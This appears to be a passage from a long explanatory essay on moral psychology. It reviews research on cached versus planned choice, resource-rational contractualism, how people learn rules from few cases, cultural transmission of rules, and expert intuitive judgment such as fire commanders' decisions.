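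Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the time limit and the stakes independently, and by checking whether a person who ignores one distinction draws others that are just as difficult. Someone who remembers every detail of a friend's excuse but none of a stranger's probably has the capacity to remember the stranger's too.

There is also some evidence against treating rewards as fixed. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) proposes that people simplify their idea of what counts as success. Participants learned which key to press for each picture, and a correct answer produced an abstract "goal" image instead of points. In an experiment with 54 people, learning got worse as the number of different goal images rose from one to four, even though only one goal mattered at a time.

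A second experiment, with 51 people, kept the number of goal images constant. In some blocks, a single feature set the goals apart. For example, they might all be filled shapes. In others, people had to consider shape, colour and fill together. They learned better when one feature was enough. Molinaro and Collins infer that people replace a list of goals with a short rule that takes little working memory to apply. How the mind does this remains an open question.

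These goals were arbitrary images that participants had known for only a few minutes, so pursuing them is very different from caring about honesty. The short rule picked out the same images as the full list, so nobody had to give up a goal to use it. The rule and the list would give different results only for new images. Someone who had learned "filled shapes are good" would count a new filled shape as good, while someone who had memorised the list would not. If people learn moral goals in the same way, a child who is told that a dozen particular lies were wrong might come to care about a rule against lying that also covers cases nobody had in mind.

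## When people follow a rule and when they reason past it

A rule learned from a dozen cases will sometimes fit the next case badly. If people follow it regardless, they repeat the same mistake, but if they check every case from scratch, the rule saves them no effort. Most people usually follow the rule and occasionally stop to think. To explain this, we need to know why rules take so little effort to follow and what people are trying to work out when they set one aside.

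### Cached and planned choice

A commuter can choose a route home by taking the turning that has worked well in the past, or by picturing the roads and working out where each turning leads. Psychologists call the first method model-free, because it uses no model of what leads to what, and the second model-based. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with an unexpected road closure. A model-based commuter can plan a detour at once, but a purely model-free one has to drive the other routes to find out how good they are.

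Model-free learning stores, or "caches", a single value for each act and adjusts it after every result:

new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

The learning rate α sets how much one result changes the value of an action. Suppose α is 0.2, a bad result counts as −1, and a child who has never shoved anyone starts at 0. After one shove that ends badly, the value of shoving is −0.2. After ten such shoves, it is about −0.89. Choosing by this number takes almost no work, because the child doesn't have to predict what the next shove would do.

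In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman used this idea to explain why people are averse to harmful acts. Shoving people usually ends badly, so the act acquires a negative value of its own. This value counts against pushing the man off the footbridge, but pulling a switch hasn't acquired one because it doesn't usually end badly. The idea could also explain why many people find it distressing to shoot someone with a fake gun even though they know it will do no harm, since the act resembles a harmful one.

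In Greene's model, an emotional reaction competes with reasoning. In Cushman's account, model-free and model-based choice both depend on values, but model-free choice attaches a value to the act, while model-based choice attaches it to the expected outcome.

### Learning to avoid hurting a stranger

Lockwood and colleagues tested how people learn which acts cause harm. They analysed data from 36 people, who each made choices in 272 trials. A wrong choice could lead to a painful electric shock, for the participant in some blocks of trials and for a stranger in others. The researchers delivered a tenth of the shocks at the end.

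In each trial, people first chose between two images. Each image led to its own coloured zone about 70% of the time and to the other image's zone the rest of the time. Inside the zone, people chose between two more images and found out whether their choice had resulted in a shock.

Suppose someone picks an image that usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to the yellow zone and a shock. A model-free learner will tend to avoid that image next time, because a shock followed it. A model-based learner will tend to pick it again, because the danger is in the yellow zone and this image usually leads elsewhere.

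People used both methods, and the researchers estimated each person's mix on a scale from 0 (entirely model-free) to 1 (entirely model-based). The average was 0.55 when people were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The difference arose mostly because people were more likely to abandon a choice that had just hurt the stranger than one that had just hurt themselves.

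People relied more on habit, which takes less mental effort than planning, when choosing for the stranger, but this doesn't seem to mean that they cared less. Their choices led to about as many shocks for the stranger as for themselves, and they took about as long to choose. Neither method avoided more shocks than the other in this task, though, so relying on habit did the stranger no harm. We can't tell from this experiment whether people would have planned more if habit had been hurting someone.

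People who more strongly rejected harming one person to help several tended to be more model-free when protecting the stranger (*r* = 0.37). This fits Cushman's account, but the analysis was exploratory, and the sample was so small that the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.62.

### Agreement as the ideal

Cached values can explain why people stick to a rule, but not how they recognise a good exception. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, proposes that people look for what everyone affected would agree to. The theory, which Cushman helped to develop, is called "resource-rational" because it holds that people make the best use of the limited time and computation they have for thinking.

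Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate over the case at hand. A common standard for the result is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains compared with having no deal. Suppose two people have ten tokens to divide, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the product is zero because the first person gains nothing, and so has no reason to agree. Giving them five each produces a total of only $15, but the highest possible product, 5 × 10 = 50.

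Since people can rarely negotiate over everything, they use cheaper methods. Levine and colleagues give the example of a hungry person who knows that a co-worker keeps granola bars in her desk. Extended to each method, from the cheapest to the most expensive, it looks like this:

| Method | What the hungry person asks |
|---|---|
| Follow a rule | Is this someone else's property? |
| Weigh welfare | Does my hunger outweigh her loss, given how much colleagues owe each other? |
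| Universalize | What if everyone here felt free to take snacks from desks? |
| Imagine a bargain | Would she say yes if I could ask her? |
| Negotiate | What does she say when I phone her? |

Other psychologists have also described moral rules as shortcuts, but to the best total outcome. The two views differ about promises. Someone who passes an accident on the way to meet a friend can imagine asking to be released from the promise, and almost any friend would agree. In Ross's numerical example, A has little reason to give up the promised benefit so that B can gain slightly more. Imagining a bargain therefore gives Ross's answer in both cases.

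The theory predicts that people will think harder when a case is unusual, because past agreements are then a poor guide, and when a mistake would have serious consequences. Both conditions are fairly easy to spot, so people can often tell that a rule is worth reconsidering without first working out the answer.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, express the choice of method as a formula. For *n* people, the best method *m* is the one that maximises:

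E[Δ*u*₁(*x*ₘ) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ)]

Here *x*ₘ is the arrangement the method reaches, each Δ*u* is one person's gain from it, *C* is the cost of using the method, and E is the expected value, used because the person is unsure what others want.

Suppose following a rule would leave each of two people 5 units better off, while imagining a bargain would lead to an arrangement worth 6 units to each. Multiplying the two people's gains gives 25 for the rule and 36 for the bargain. If we subtract 1 for the effort of applying the rule and 15 for the effort of imagining the bargain, the rule scores higher, 24 to 21. If the stakes double and the effort stays the same, the products become 100 and 144, and the bargain scores higher, 129 to 99.

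This version of the formula is flawed because measuring the same gains in units half the size also doubles every number, which would switch the choice of method. To cancel this out, one would have to multiply the effort values by four for two people and eight for three. The formula captures the idea of a trade-off, but it can't predict anyone's choices until someone specifies how to compare effort with gains.

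### "What if everyone felt free to do that?"

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied cases in which an act is harmless if a few people do it and disastrous if many do. In one case, twenty people on holiday are fishing in a lake when a powerful new hook comes on the market. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish population collapses. John wants to use the hook, and he knows that nobody else will.

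In one version of the story, only John is interested in using the hook, while in the other, everybody else would like to use it too but has decided not to, out of concern for the fish. John's act has the same harmless effect in both versions, and no rule forbids it. Yet 76% of people found it acceptable when nobody else was interested, compared with 44% when everybody was. The researchers tested 608 people using this story and similar ones about hunting and foraging.

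People might have inferred from the others' restraint that the community disapproved of the hook. To test this, the researchers described neighbours who all declined to use it because they were committed to traditional fishing. John's use of the hook was accepted by 51% of people when widespread use would have destroyed the fish population, compared with 93% when it would have done no damage. The neighbours behaved identically in both versions, so a norm inferred from their behaviour can't explain the difference.

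People seem to ask what would happen if everyone felt *free* to do the act, rather than what would happen if everyone did it. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to. In the researchers' model, the chance that someone accepts an act depends on *U*(0) − *U*(*n*), where *U*(0) is how well things go if nobody does it and *U*(*n*) is how well they go if all *n* people who want to do it do so.

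Another experiment tested whose welfare people have in mind. John now runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would raise his profits. If all the fishermen used it too, the fish would die, but his business would be fine. Still, 71% of people accepted his using the oil when nobody else was interested, compared with 42% when everybody was. They were evidently thinking about the fishermen, and not just about whether the practice would backfire on John.

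Many people did not reason this way. In a further experiment, 350 people judged the hook six times, with a different number of interested people each time. Of these participants, 55% always found John's act acceptable and 18% never did. Only 27% changed their answers, and their approval fell most sharply where the fish would start to suffer. The researchers had excluded half of the original 700 participants for failing questions about the story, so these shares may not hold for people in general.

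The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that people rarely universalize without training in philosophy. Levine and colleagues found signs of it in children aged 4 to 11, who were more willing to let a boy take a stone from a path when no other child wanted one. But the evidence is thin. Of the 180 children who judged two such stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

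### Jumping the queue

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, studied a more familiar rule, the one against jumping a queue. They asked 301 people about 25 reasons for doing so at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. Each person judged the cases from one place. At the deli, for example, one customer has dropped a soup spoon and needs another, one wants to buy a second soda, and one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar.

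Approval varied widely across the cases, and many cases had intermediate levels of approval. A rule such as "You may skip the queue if you don't want the main thing people are queuing for" explained only part of this variation. Awad and colleagues took the intermediate levels as a hint that people weren't using a simple rule. But each person could only answer yes or no, so people using different simple rules would also produce intermediate levels.

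Participants also rated how the queue-jumper and the people waiting would fare, and how things would go if everyone in the same situation jumped the queue. The last rating was the one most strongly correlated with whether people accepted the act. This fits universalization, but people who already approved of an exception may have tended to imagine mild consequences. Asking for the ratings before or after the judgments made no difference to the judgments, so the order of the questions doesn't settle whether the ratings influenced the judgments or the judgments influenced the ratings.

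### Painting a neighbour's house blue

*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on imagined bargaining, which the researchers call "virtual bargaining". A mysterious stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. The acts range from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house, and the sums from $100 to $1 million. For some participants, the stranger threatens to kill Hank's son instead of offering money.

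The researchers asked 360 people whether Hank could accept. They asked another 100 how much money they would want for letting someone do each of these things to their own property. Approval rose with the size of the offer and fell with the amount the second group wanted, as one would expect if people were imagining whether the neighbour would agree in return for a share of the money.

But the same pattern would appear if people simply wanted the largest total benefit, or if they thought Hank should care somewhat about his neighbour. A second experiment separated these explanations. Hank can earn $1 million by painting the house of a man called Steve, whom he has never met and can't reach in time. He has also read about Carol, another stranger, whose house someone painted by mistake. The 163 participants chose the most moral option for Hank:

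| Option | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Accept and pay Steve only | 42.3% |
| Accept and pay Carol only | 0% |
| Accept and pay both | 10.4% |
| Accept and give the money to charity | 1.8% |
| Accept and keep the money | 3.7% |
| Refuse | 41.7% |

Someone trying to do the most good would probably choose charity. Someone equally concerned for Steve and Carol would have no reason to favour Steve, since both have suffered the same thing. But most of those who would accept the offer wanted to pay Steve, whose agreement Hank would have needed.

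The people who gave these answers might have been overriding one rule with another rather than imagining a negotiation. The rule "Pay for the damage you do" would also favour Steve over Carol. In the first experiment, many people thought Hank owed his neighbour half the money, but they could have been following the common rule of splitting a windfall equally.

### Do people weigh cost against benefit?

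The theory's most distinctive claim is that people choose between these methods by weighing the benefit of thinking harder against the effort it takes. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) tested this by changing the stakes in two dilemmas. As predicted, people were more likely to use a more demanding method instead of a general rule when the stakes were higher.

This supports the theory, but raising the stakes can also change the answer. When the stranger offers Hank more money, careful thought becomes more worthwhile, but there is also more money to share with the neighbour. So someone who imagines a bargain in every case, whatever the effort, would also approve more often as the offer rises.

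Awad and colleagues think universalizing probably takes deliberate effort, but they acknowledge that this needs more evidence. Researchers could test it by having people judge John's hook or Hank's offer while remembering a pattern of dots. If the theory is right, people under this mental load should fall back on rules more often. That result is far from guaranteed, because mental load changed few verdicts in sacrificial dilemmas.

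Unless the effort and benefit of thinking are measured independently, the theory can explain almost any choice, because researchers can conclude that thinking was worth the effort whenever someone departs from a rule and not worth it whenever someone follows one. Levine, Franklin and their colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to model how much effort each method takes and how accurate it is. The separate claims about universalization and bargaining are easier to test. They would have been contradicted if approval of the hook had stayed level at the point where the fish begin to suffer, or if people had wanted to pay Steve and Carol equally.

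It is harder to argue that Hank's critics were saving effort. In the first experiment, about 60% of participants rejected every act they judged, yet it takes only a moment to realise that most people would accept a blue mailbox in exchange for half a million dollars. Perhaps these participants believed that only actual consent could give Hank the right to touch the property. They would then disagree morally with the bargainers, and more time to think might not change that. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a commentary on the theory, likewise argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use.

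Lieder, Cheung and Maier object in *What is Morality for* that other moral theories can also be combined with limited resources. Replacing the product of gains in the formula with their sum gives a utilitarian version, which also predicts that people will follow rules in ordinary cases and think harder in unusual ones. Evidence that people economise on thought therefore doesn't show that they are aiming for agreement.

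Bargaining doesn't easily explain some moral judgments. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, points to concern for animals and for people not yet born, neither of whom can negotiate. Levine, Chater and their colleagues had already excluded some judgments from the theory, such as condemnation of victimless acts and the duty to care for one's own children. They also discuss a worker who accepts terrible pay because every alternative is worse. The Nash solution gives less to someone in such a weak position, but many people think the deal is wrong even though both sides agreed to it.

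### What exceptions reveal about values

People who suspend a rule for good reason care about more than the rule. When the stranger offered money, few of the acts against the neighbour's property had the approval of more than half the participants. Approval was higher when the damage would save the life of Hank's son. Different people judged the two kinds of case, so we can't say which individuals would have changed their minds. But many people who would refuse any sum on the neighbour's behalf would probably break the same rule to save a child.

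People who suspend a rule can still care about what it protects. Of the 95 participants who thought Hank should paint Steve's house, 86 wanted Steve to receive some of the money. They set aside the rule against interfering with his property, but they still thought Hank owed him something.

Refusing to make an exception is weaker evidence about values, because some people who always refuse may be thinking about the effect on the fish rather than applying a crude prohibition. In the fishing experiments, 18% of people rejected John's hook however many others were interested. When the researchers asked a separate group about the consequences, 14.6% thought that even one person using the hook would make things worse.

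Flexibility can also have less admirable causes. Levine, Chater and their colleagues expect people to question a rule when they stand to gain from a new bargain. Suppose two colleagues want the same vacant office, and under the usual rule it goes to whoever has worked there longer. If the newer colleague argues that this case is special, they may have noticed something relevant that isn't covered by the rule, or they may just want the office. One way to find out is to ask whether they would accept the same argument from someone who had joined after them.

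## Learning moral rules from few cases

Children have to work out moral rules from what people tell them about particular acts, and many different rules fit the same few acts. If learners tend to choose the simplest rule that fits, seeing few cases or having limited memory could leave them with simpler values, not just simpler ways of deciding.

### Short rules are easier to learn

The best evidence that people find simple rules easier to learn comes from research on non-moral categories. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Jacob Feldman (2000) studied categories that depend on a few yes-or-no features. He measured a category's complexity by counting every mention of a feature in its shortest logical formula. This is description length in a language that contains only "and", "or" and "not".

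To see how the measure works, suppose there are eight kinds of lie, depending on whether the lie benefits the liar, whether it deceives a friend and whether the stakes are high. Four of the eight are wrong:

| Which lies are wrong | Length of formula |
|---|---|
| Those that benefit the liar | 1 |
| Those that benefit the liar and deceive a friend, and those that do neither | 4 |
| Those with exactly one of the three features, or all three | 10 |

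Listing the four wrong kinds in full would take 12 mentions, so the last formula saves hardly anything.

Feldman's participants learned "species" of amoeba that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. A screen showed every possible amoeba for 10 to 20 seconds, with members of the species in the top half and the rest below. People then saw the amoebas one at a time and said whether each belonged. Across 41 types of category and 215 people, accuracy fell as the shortest formula defining the species got longer. Accuracy was higher when the species was the smaller of the two groups. These two factors explained about half the variance in accuracy. Feldman acknowledged that much remained unexplained, especially in categories with four features.

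Feldman's neatest result is weaker than it looks. Categories with three features and four members come in six types, and he gave them lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. These match the order of difficulty that Roger Shepard and colleagues found in 1961 and that Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) found again in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*. But Feldman used approximate methods to shorten the formulas, and they missed some shorter ones. One example is the rule "When the stakes are high, it's wrong to deceive a friend; when they're low, it's wrong to lie for your own benefit." He scored its type at 6, but the formula "high and friend, or low and self-serving" needs only four mentions. The second rule in the table is just as short, yet people find its type easier. That rule lets them ignore the stakes, so the number of features a rule uses probably matters as well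 as its length.

In *The logic of human learning* (2000), the psychologist Nick Chater called Feldman's finding important but left open whether it extends to other kinds of concept. Feldman's participants saw every amoeba already sorted, so they never had to guess about a new one, as people learning moral rules must. The experiment also shows only what people can retain after a few seconds, whereas children have years to learn about lying.

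### Reading a rule narrowly

Children rarely see every case, and adults seldom tell them exactly where a rule stops. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* (2021) that children can work out much of a rule's scope by sound statistical reasoning. He relies mainly on the "size principle": when several rules fit the examples, the examples best support the rule that covers the fewest cases.

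Joshua May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the principle with dice. A friend picks a die at random from a set of dice with six to ten sides, rolls it 12 times and never gets more than 5. Any of the dice could produce those rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to produce them as the ten-sided one.

For a rule *h* that covers |*h*| kinds of case, the probability of getting *n* particular examples by random draws is:

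P(examples | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

Suppose a child is learning about promises. A narrow rule forbids breaking one's own promises to friends or family, which covers two kinds of violation. A broad rule also forbids letting other people break their promises to friends or family, which brings the total to four. The child hears about three violations, and in each one somebody broke their own promise. The probability of these examples is (1/2)³ = 1/8 under the narrow rule and (1/4)³ = 1/64 under the broad one, so they are 8 times as probable under the narrow rule. If the two rules seemed equally plausible at first, the child should be 89% confident in the narrow one after hearing the examples.

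This calculation doesn't assume limited memory, so a learner with perfect recall and unlimited time would reach the same answer from the same three examples. It does assume that the examples are a fair sample of what the rule covers. But parents mostly correct children for what the children themselves do, so they may never mention letting others break promises, even if they disapprove of it. A child who understood this would infer much less from the absence of such examples.

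*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses the size principle to explain why people don't read moral rules as utilitarian ones. Someone with the narrow rule against breaking their own promises would not break one to stop others from breaking two, though someone with the broad rule of minimizing broken promises might. Likewise, some people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge may be following a rule about their own acts, learned from examples that were all about people's own acts, rather than using "don't kill" as a shortcut to good consequences.

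In the experiments by Nichols and colleagues, people saw examples of violations and then judged new cases. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the research, reports that when the examples showed someone causing an outcome, people extended the rule to similar acts with similar outcomes, but not to failures to prevent such an outcome.

Ayars and Nichols (2017) reported in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example was enough to produce this reading. The size principle can't easily explain that by itself, since one example would favour the narrow promise rule by only 2 to 1. People seem to expect in advance that a rule will be about what they do. Ayars and Nichols suggested that people learn this expectation from earlier rules, most of which are also about what they do.

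They tested the idea by changing which rules people learned first. Participants who had learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think a new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome than participants who had learned three rules against producing one. Learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. In another study, people who read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents. A person's first few rules may therefore affect how they interpret many later ones.

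### Narrower is not always simpler

"Don't break your promises" is narrower and shorter than "Don't break your promises or let other people break theirs". But narrowing a rule often makes it longer. An example in *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* uses made-up three-syllable words. One rule requires a word's first two syllables to match, and another requires it to end in "di". With ten syllables to choose from, each rule allows 100 words, but only ten words satisfy both. Three words that satisfy both therefore favour the longer, combined rule over either short one by 1,000 to 1.

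Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, studied a choice of this kind with 480 adults. Two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, live on an island, and about a third of each group wear hats. Participants saw four hat-wearers, all from one group, and learned that each was breaking a rule. The rule could be "No hats" or the longer and narrower "Glerks can't wear hats".

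When the group that supplied the examples made up 20% of the islanders, the size principle favoured the narrow rule by 5⁴, or 625, to 1, but adults still applied the rule to the other group 28% of the time. When the group made up 80%, the odds were only about 2.4 to 1, and adults applied the rule to the other group 48% of the time. Their answers shifted in the direction the size principle predicts, but by much less than it predicts.

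Partington and colleagues infer that people start with a bias towards broad rules, but no single starting bias fits both results. If answers reflect probabilities, the 28% implies starting odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of the broad rule, while the 48% implies only about 2 to 1. A likelier explanation is that people don't treat four examples from the same video as four separate pieces of evidence.

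The researchers repeated the study with 120 children. When the examples came from the small group, children aged five and six applied the rule to everyone in 62% of the usable trials, compared with 24% for those aged seven and eight. The younger children therefore preferred the shorter rule, as one would expect if tighter limits produce simpler rules. But they may just have assumed that rules usually apply to everybody, or that the difference between Hibbles and Glerks was unimportant. The children were also only working out what an imaginary island forbids, which they could do without caring about the rule.

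Learners need a preference that counteracts the size principle. If every logically possible rule were equally plausible at first, the best one would cover only the cases already seen. A child who had heard about three broken promises would conclude that those three were wrong and learn nothing about a fourth.

A preference for short rules could draw people toward simple ones. Suppose a child initially favours a short, broad rule by 8 to 1 over a longer rule that covers half as many kinds of case. Each example that fits both rules doubles the odds in favour of the longer one. After one example the short rule still leads by 4 to 1, after three the odds are even, and after six the longer rule leads by 8 to 1. If so, people who have seen few cases will have simpler rules than people who have seen many, even if their memories are equally good. Their rules should become more detailed as they see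 more cases, unless they stop paying attention to new ones.

### A rule and its exceptions

Parents who tell children not to lie rarely list the exceptions. May suggests that children learn them from experience, partly by noticing that nobody punishes white lies and that such lies seldom hurt anyone. Children could keep the rule and remember these cases alongside it.

Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, proposed that people learn categories by looking for a simple rule that works most of the time, then memorising the cases it gets wrong. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998), in *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces*, give an example with nine objects, each with four features that can take two values. A rule that uses only the first feature sorts seven of the objects correctly, and remembering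 three features of each of the other two is enough to sort those. Memorising all nine objects would mean storing 36 feature values, but the rule and its exceptions need only eight. Another person might build a rule on the third feature and memorise different exceptions, so people who learn from the same cases can end up with different rules.

Some good evidence supports the model. After learning a category, people remembered the exceptions better than the objects that fit the rule. The model also did reasonably well at reproducing differences in how individuals sorted new objects, while a leading theory based only on stored examples failed badly. But Sangsup Choi, in *Evaluating categorization and connectionistic models of conceptual rule learning*, found that another model based on stored examples better accounted for how people improved with practice. Nosofsky and Palmeri themselves thought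 that a full theory would need stored examples as well as rules.

In the 1994 model, an exception applies only to objects that match its stored features exactly, while in the 1998 model it can also apply to similar objects. A child who remembers that it was fine to praise Grandma's ugly sweater might therefore make an exception to the rule against lying only for that sweater, or for unwanted presents in general.

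Different memory limits also favour different ways of judging. In *Strategy selection in judgment*, Hoffmann (2014) found that working memory was the better predictor of how well people judged by rules, while memory for past events was more closely linked to how well they judged by similarity to earlier cases. Someone with poor working memory but an excellent memory for events might therefore do best to rely on hundreds of remembered cases.

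All this evidence comes from sorting objects. McHugh and colleagues (2021) argue that moral judgment is a kind of categorisation. If so, the findings could reasonably be applied to morality. But they also say that moral categories change with context, which fits a store of remembered cases better than a fixed rule. There is little direct evidence about moral learning. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, participants adapted more when cost-benefit reasoning kept succeeding than when moral rules did, perhaps because the relevant rule changed from one dilemma to the next.

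### Passing rules on

A small preference for simplicity can have a large effect when each learner teaches the next. Simon Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, describes an experiment in which people redrew an abstract picture, with each person's drawing becoming the next person's model. Pictures drawn from memory became steadily simpler, while those drawn with the model in view changed but stayed as complex as the original.

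In another experiment, people learned made-up words for 27 scenes, which differed in colour, shape and movement. Each person saw half of the words and then named all 27 scenes. Their answers became the language that the next person learned. After ten people, some languages had as few as two words left. The losses were systematic. For example, a language might stop distinguishing colours but still distinguish movements.

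The result changed when people had to use the words. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015), pairs of people learned a language and then played a game in which one named a scene and the other had to pick it out. The 12 scenes combined three shapes with four textures. As the language passed from pair to pair, the words came to have one part for the shape and another for the texture. Seven parts were then enough to name all 12 scenes, so the language was easier to learn but still had a different word for each scene. When the same pair kept playing and never taught anyone new, the words stayed distinct but weren't built from parts in this way.

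People may simplify more when they speak than when they learn. Keogh, Kirby and Culbertson (2024) taught people an artificial language in which some forms varied, and loaded their working memory while they were either learning or speaking. Variation disappeared when memory was loaded during speaking, although biases in learning better explained how random variation became predictable. Perfors (2011), in *Memory limitations alone do not lead to over-regularization*, also found that limited memory was not enough to make adult learners remove irregularities.

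Something similar could happen with morality. A tired parent who thinks some lies are kind may say only "Don't lie", and a child who hears nothing else may come to value honesty without exceptions. The child would then have simpler values than the parent because of a limit on what the parent could put into words.

None of these experiments passed moral rules from person to person. Children also learn by watching their parents and by arguing with siblings about whether a shove was an accident, as well as from what their parents tell them. Those arguments could preserve distinctions as the naming game did, because a child accused of shoving on purpose needs everyone else to distinguish accidents from deliberate shoves. Researchers could test this by having people pass on verdicts about accidental and deliberate harm, with only some of them also having to settle disputes.

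## How experts judge, and how much information they use

Fire officers, nurses and judges see thousands of similar cases and often decide the next one in seconds. Many philosophers and psychologists think that experts notice more about a situation than beginners do and can respond to it without working anything out. If so, quick judgments need not be crude. Others have found that experts use fewer pieces of information than beginners. Both could be right, because one piece of information can sum up many others.

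### From rules to situations

The brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, an applied mathematician and a philosopher, developed an influential account of how people become experts. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), they drew on pilots, chess players and people learning a second language. They argued that beginners rely on abstract rules and that only experience with concrete cases takes them further. They therefore rejected the common view that people improve by moving from concrete cases to abstract principles.

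The stages have since changed names. Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, gives the version that is now standard, with learning to drive as an example:

- **Novice:** follows rules about features that anyone can recognise, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer reads 10.
- **Advanced beginner:** has learned from examples to recognise things that are hard to define, and changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing.
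- **Competent:** notices more than they can deal with, so they choose a plan and ignore whatever doesn't matter to it. Leaving a freeway, they think about speed and not about gears.
- **Proficient:** feels at once that the car is going too fast for a wet curve, but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off.
- **Expert:** lifts their foot off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount, without comparing alternatives.

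The novice's rule uses one cue and fits in a sentence, but following it on a hill stalls the car. Competent drivers cope with limited attention by deliberately ignoring some information. With more practice they no longer need to, because they gradually divide situations that once looked alike into smaller classes, each with its own response. On this account, the people who simplify most deliberately have some experience but are not yet experts.

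Dreyfus estimates that an expert chess player can distinguish about 100,000 types of position. He and his colleagues asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan still more than held his own in a series of games against a slightly weaker master. Adding the numbers is a much heavier mental load than remembering a pattern of dots, yet he could still respond to complicated positions. But this was an informal test of one player, and Dreyfus doesn't report how much better Kaplan would have done without the numbers.

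The brothers later applied their model to ethics. They argued that moral principles belong to the beginner's stage, and that people with long experience respond to each situation as it comes.

### Virtue without a rulebook

The philosopher John McDowell had already defended a similar view of virtue in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), without relying on studies of skill. He described kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, something like a capacity to perceive. Kind people see that a situation calls for a certain act and need no further reason to do it. They may be unable to explain the act except by saying that it was the thing to do.

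Being kind takes more than noticing other people's feelings. Suppose an act will upset one person, but another person has a right to it. Someone who responded only to feelings would wrongly refuse to do it. A kind person also has to notice the right and see that it matters more here. McDowell concluded that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all, and that "kindness" and "fairness" name different uses of a single complex ability.

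McDowell also argued that no set of rules can capture this ability, a claim that philosophers call uncodifiability. However subtle a moral code someone drew up, cases would eventually arise in which applying it mechanically struck them as wrong, and not always because they had changed their mind. He used an example from Wittgenstein to answer the objection that a person who judges consistently must be following some rule. A pupil learning to add 2 each time does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008. The pupil's answers up to 1000 fit both what the teacher meant and what the pupil did next. So even in arithmetic, grasping a formula doesn't by itself explain why people carry on in the same way.

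This may be right about formulas, but McDowell's case for uncodifiability rests largely on what he expects an unprejudiced reader to find plausible. He also accepts Aristotle's view that moral generalisations can hold for the most part. Even if no formula captures a person's values, they could still have a finite description. A chess master's knowledge doesn't fit into a few principles, but it might fit into a very long list of positions and responses. If moral knowledge is similar, an experienced adult's values have a long description length, and any short statement of them is only an approximation.

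McDowell's virtuous person also decides differently from Ross's, who weighs one duty against another. McDowell thought that when courage requires someone to stay in a dangerous place, a courageous person doesn't weigh the danger against the reason for staying, because in those circumstances the danger is no reason to leave at all. He called this "silencing". The person would seem to an observer to have acted on a single consideration, but they had to understand the whole situation to know which considerations to disregard.

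### How fire commanders decide

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco studied how experts decide when lives are at stake and there is almost no time. They interviewed 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently.

The researchers had initially expected officers to compare two options. But they found signs that an officer had compared options in fewer than 12% of these decisions. In 127 of the 156 decisions, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works for that type. Most decisions took less than a minute, and the officers often didn't feel that they had made a decision.

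Klein and his colleagues called their account the recognition-primed decision model. It has four steps:

1. The officer takes in the cues at the scene and recognises a familiar type of situation.
2. This brings to mind what should happen next, along with a queue of possible responses, starting with the most typical.
3. If there is time, the officer imagines carrying out the first response.
4. The officer then uses that response, changes it, or rejects it and moves on to the next.

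In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass. The commander considered three ways to secure her in less than a minute. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it attaches from the front and she was lying face down. He imagined turning her over and realized this would endanger both her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. These belts fasten easily from behind.

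The belt was made for firefighters in thick coats, so the woman slipped out of it, and the crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler. He hadn't thought of it because firefighters no longer regarded ropes as a main rescue tool. Recognition is fast because it brings only a few responses to mind, so it may miss a good one.

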